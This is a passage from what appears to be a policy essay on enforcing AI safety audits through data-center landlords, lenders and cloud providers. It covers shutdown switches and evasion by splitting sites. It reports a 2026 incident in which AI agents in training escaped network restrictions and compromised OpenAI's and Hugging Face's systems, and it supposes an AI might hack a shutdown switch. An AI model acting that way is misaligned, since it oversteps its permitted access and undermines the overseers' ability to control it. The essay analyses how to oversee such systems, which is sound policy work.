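The neocloud now has chips and nowhere to run them. When it stops paying its own lender, that lender can seize and sell the chips. The law requires the sale to be commercially reasonable, and the neocloud may argue that the price was too low or that the lender gave up its rights by waiting. The lender will want to move quickly because the rental price of chips can fall fast. Quinn Emanuel cites an estimate that rental prices for H100s fell by 70 to 90 percent from 2023.

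Another cloud company buys the chips, leases the hall and looks for customers, and the developer is an obvious one. The developer never owed any of the debt, and it still has its model, which is software it can copy to another data center. The landlord and the neocloud may both be out of business by then. The developer has lost some weeks or months of computing, and the model that failed its audit is running again in the same hall.

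A law would make this outcome less likely if it attached the condition to the building, so that it bound every later owner and tenant, or if it required every large provider of space or computing to ask for the certificate. Lenders could also make it less likely by using a smaller penalty earlier, such as withholding one stage of a loan. In the deal that finances chips for Anthropic, lenders release $34.5 billion in about 16 stages. If the stages were equal, withholding one would hold back about $2.2 billion of new chips and leave the existing ones running.

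A lender should avoid directing the safety work itself, whatever penalty it chooses. If the borrower goes bankrupt, Quinn Emanuel expects courts to ask whether the lender had crossed "from creditor to controller". If it had, and had also behaved unfairly, it could be repaid after other creditors.

### Moving, splitting and subletting

A developer could respond to strict conditions by moving abroad. For the same reason, Heim and colleagues accepted that their cloud scheme depended on several countries adopting it. But moving abroad doesn't always take a developer beyond the reach of US law. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examined 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States. US companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but these made up 48 percent of total investment. Among projects with a stated AI purpose, the US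 share of investment was 56 percent.

International law allows a state to regulate its own companies' conduct abroad, so the United States could require these operators to report large users or ask for certificates. The host country might object, and it controls the site. The estimates are also rough. Richardson and colleagues stopped collecting data in 2024, measured investment instead of computing power, and could not identify the operator of projects worth 36 percent of the total. They counted companies that run data centers or sell cloud services there, so their findings support placing a duty on operators more than on funds that only own the buildings.

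Splitting the work is an easier way around the threshold report. A developer that needs 77 megawatts, enough for the 60,000-chip cluster in the 2024 proposals, could rent four halls of about 19 megawatts from four landlords, keeping each under 25 megawatts. But the register would still show the total, because each landlord would have to report any tenant above 1 megawatt. To stay out of the register, the developer would need at least 78 sites, which would require more fiber and add delay. It could also hide its total by renting through shell companies with false owners, which banks have struggled to detect, or from cloud companies whose customers the register doesn't list.

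Subletting is a drafting problem. An audit term modeled on the subletting clause in CoreWeave's lease would miss developers that use the computers over a network. The term should apply to anyone who uses more than a stated amount of computing, including the tenant. Heim and colleagues took the same view of cloud companies and argued that an AI company shouldn't escape the rules by calling its use internal.

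### Secrets, private judgment and rival interests

A tenant register would have to overcome confidentiality clauses and keep tenants' locations from spies. Congress can override the clauses, and King & Spalding note that Warner's data center bill would void any that blocked its required disclosures. That bill would make the information public, which suits water use better than tenants' names, so a tenant register could instead go to one authority with a duty of secrecy. Audit reports could also stay confidential, since the landlord would only need to know whether the developer passed.

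A more basic objection is that private firms shouldn't judge safety. Landlords don't have the expertise, and an unaccountable company could exclude a developer whose politics or business it disliked.

An incident at OpenAI in 2026 shows how difficult the judgment can be. Between May and July, AI agents in its training and evaluations got around network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, engineers saw some of the unauthorized traffic in May but didn't understand what it meant until an audit in July. A landlord that saw only power use and encrypted traffic would have had even less information.

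The best reply is to leave the judging to a specialist body. Leading AI companies have proposed one modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organization that oversees US brokerages. It could license auditors and decide what counts as passing an audit. But if the industry paid for it, outsiders would reasonably question whether it would ever fail a large member, so a government agency would need to supervise it and hear appeals.

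Conflicts of interest affect lenders as well as landlords. Quinn Emanuel points out that Blue Owl manages project companies for both Meta and Oracle, which could cause a conflict if one of them got into trouble. If a site that Oracle leased for OpenAI failed an audit, Blue Owl's response could help or hurt Meta, which competes with OpenAI. Auditors also have a conflict when the developer chooses and pays them. The law could let a regulator assign the auditor, and require landlords and lenders to accept any valid certificate without adding demands of their own. That would leave landlords and lenders little room for favoritism, but it would also stop them from acting on a well-founded concern about something the auditor had missed.

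### The danger of an off-switch

A government could misuse the power to shut down a data center, for example against a company that had criticized it. Criminals or a hostile state could try to hack the shutdown switch, and so might an AI system, given what OpenAI's agents did to their own company's infrastructure. A mistaken shutdown could also cut off businesses and public services that had nothing to do with any dangerous model.

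Lawmakers could reduce these risks by requiring that the switch not be connected to any network. Staff at the site would open the breakers by hand, after confirming a signed order with two officials. The order would expire after a few days unless a court extended it. Staff would also lower the load in steps to protect the grid. A manual shutdown would be slower than a remote command, so it would suit a danger that develops over hours better than one that develops in seconds.

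Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that an untested power to stop is "a claim, not a fact". To test this power, the landlord would have to turn off a data hall, which it could do during planned maintenance or before the tenant moves in.

An order could cut power to one hall and leave the rest of the building running, which would protect other tenants. But if the cloud company's other customers shared that hall, they would lose power too. An authority should therefore first order the cloud company to suspend the developer's account, which is far more precise. Cutting the power makes sense mainly when the cloud company refuses or when nobody can trust the software controls. Even then, it stops only the copies of a model that run in that hall.

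### Chipmakers, cloud companies and developers

A chipmaker's refusal to sell is harder to get around than a landlord's refusal to lease, because few companies make the most advanced chips. Belfield proposes rewarding countries and companies that accept common rules with access to those chips. However, a chipmaker has this influence mainly before delivery and usually can't see how a buyer uses the chips. A landlord knows less about the chips but stays in contact with the site for 15 years.

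Cloud companies have continuing contact with their customers and better information than landlords do. A draft bill in the US Congress (2026) would therefore require US cloud providers to check the identities of foreign customers, but not domestic ones, to find out whether certain foreign entities use American data centers to train AI. For most of the duties above, the cloud company is the better choice, and the landlord is useful mainly for confirming what the cloud company reports.

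Suppliers can do little about a model once its developer has published the weights, because anyone can download them, and many of these *open-weight* models can run outside the large clouds. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews proposals for overseeing AI through intermediaries and concludes that such oversight is necessary but insufficient, partly for this reason. A landlord's certificate would make a difference only if it came before publication.

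Regulating developers directly doesn't depend on a chain of contracts, and it applies equally whether they own or lease their data centers. Warner's Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release, and to list the model in a public registry. Developers wouldn't need the agency's approval to release it. King & Spalding thinks Warner's bills are unlikely to pass in their current form before this Congress ends. In the House, Representative Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act would also have the federal government directly oversee how companies develop and deploy frontier AI.

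Direct rules can have weak penalties. The Secure AI Act's minimum fine is $100,000 a day, while CoreWeave's rent for its 150-megawatt building in North Dakota is an estimated $770,000 a day. A developer might treat the minimum fine as a modest addition to its rent, but losing access to the next building would cost it more.

Direct rules also rely heavily on what developers tell the government. A developer could falsely say it had no large training run under way, or leave a new site off its list. With a tenant register, an inspector could see that the developer's cloud provider had just leased another 300 megawatts, and would know which building to visit.
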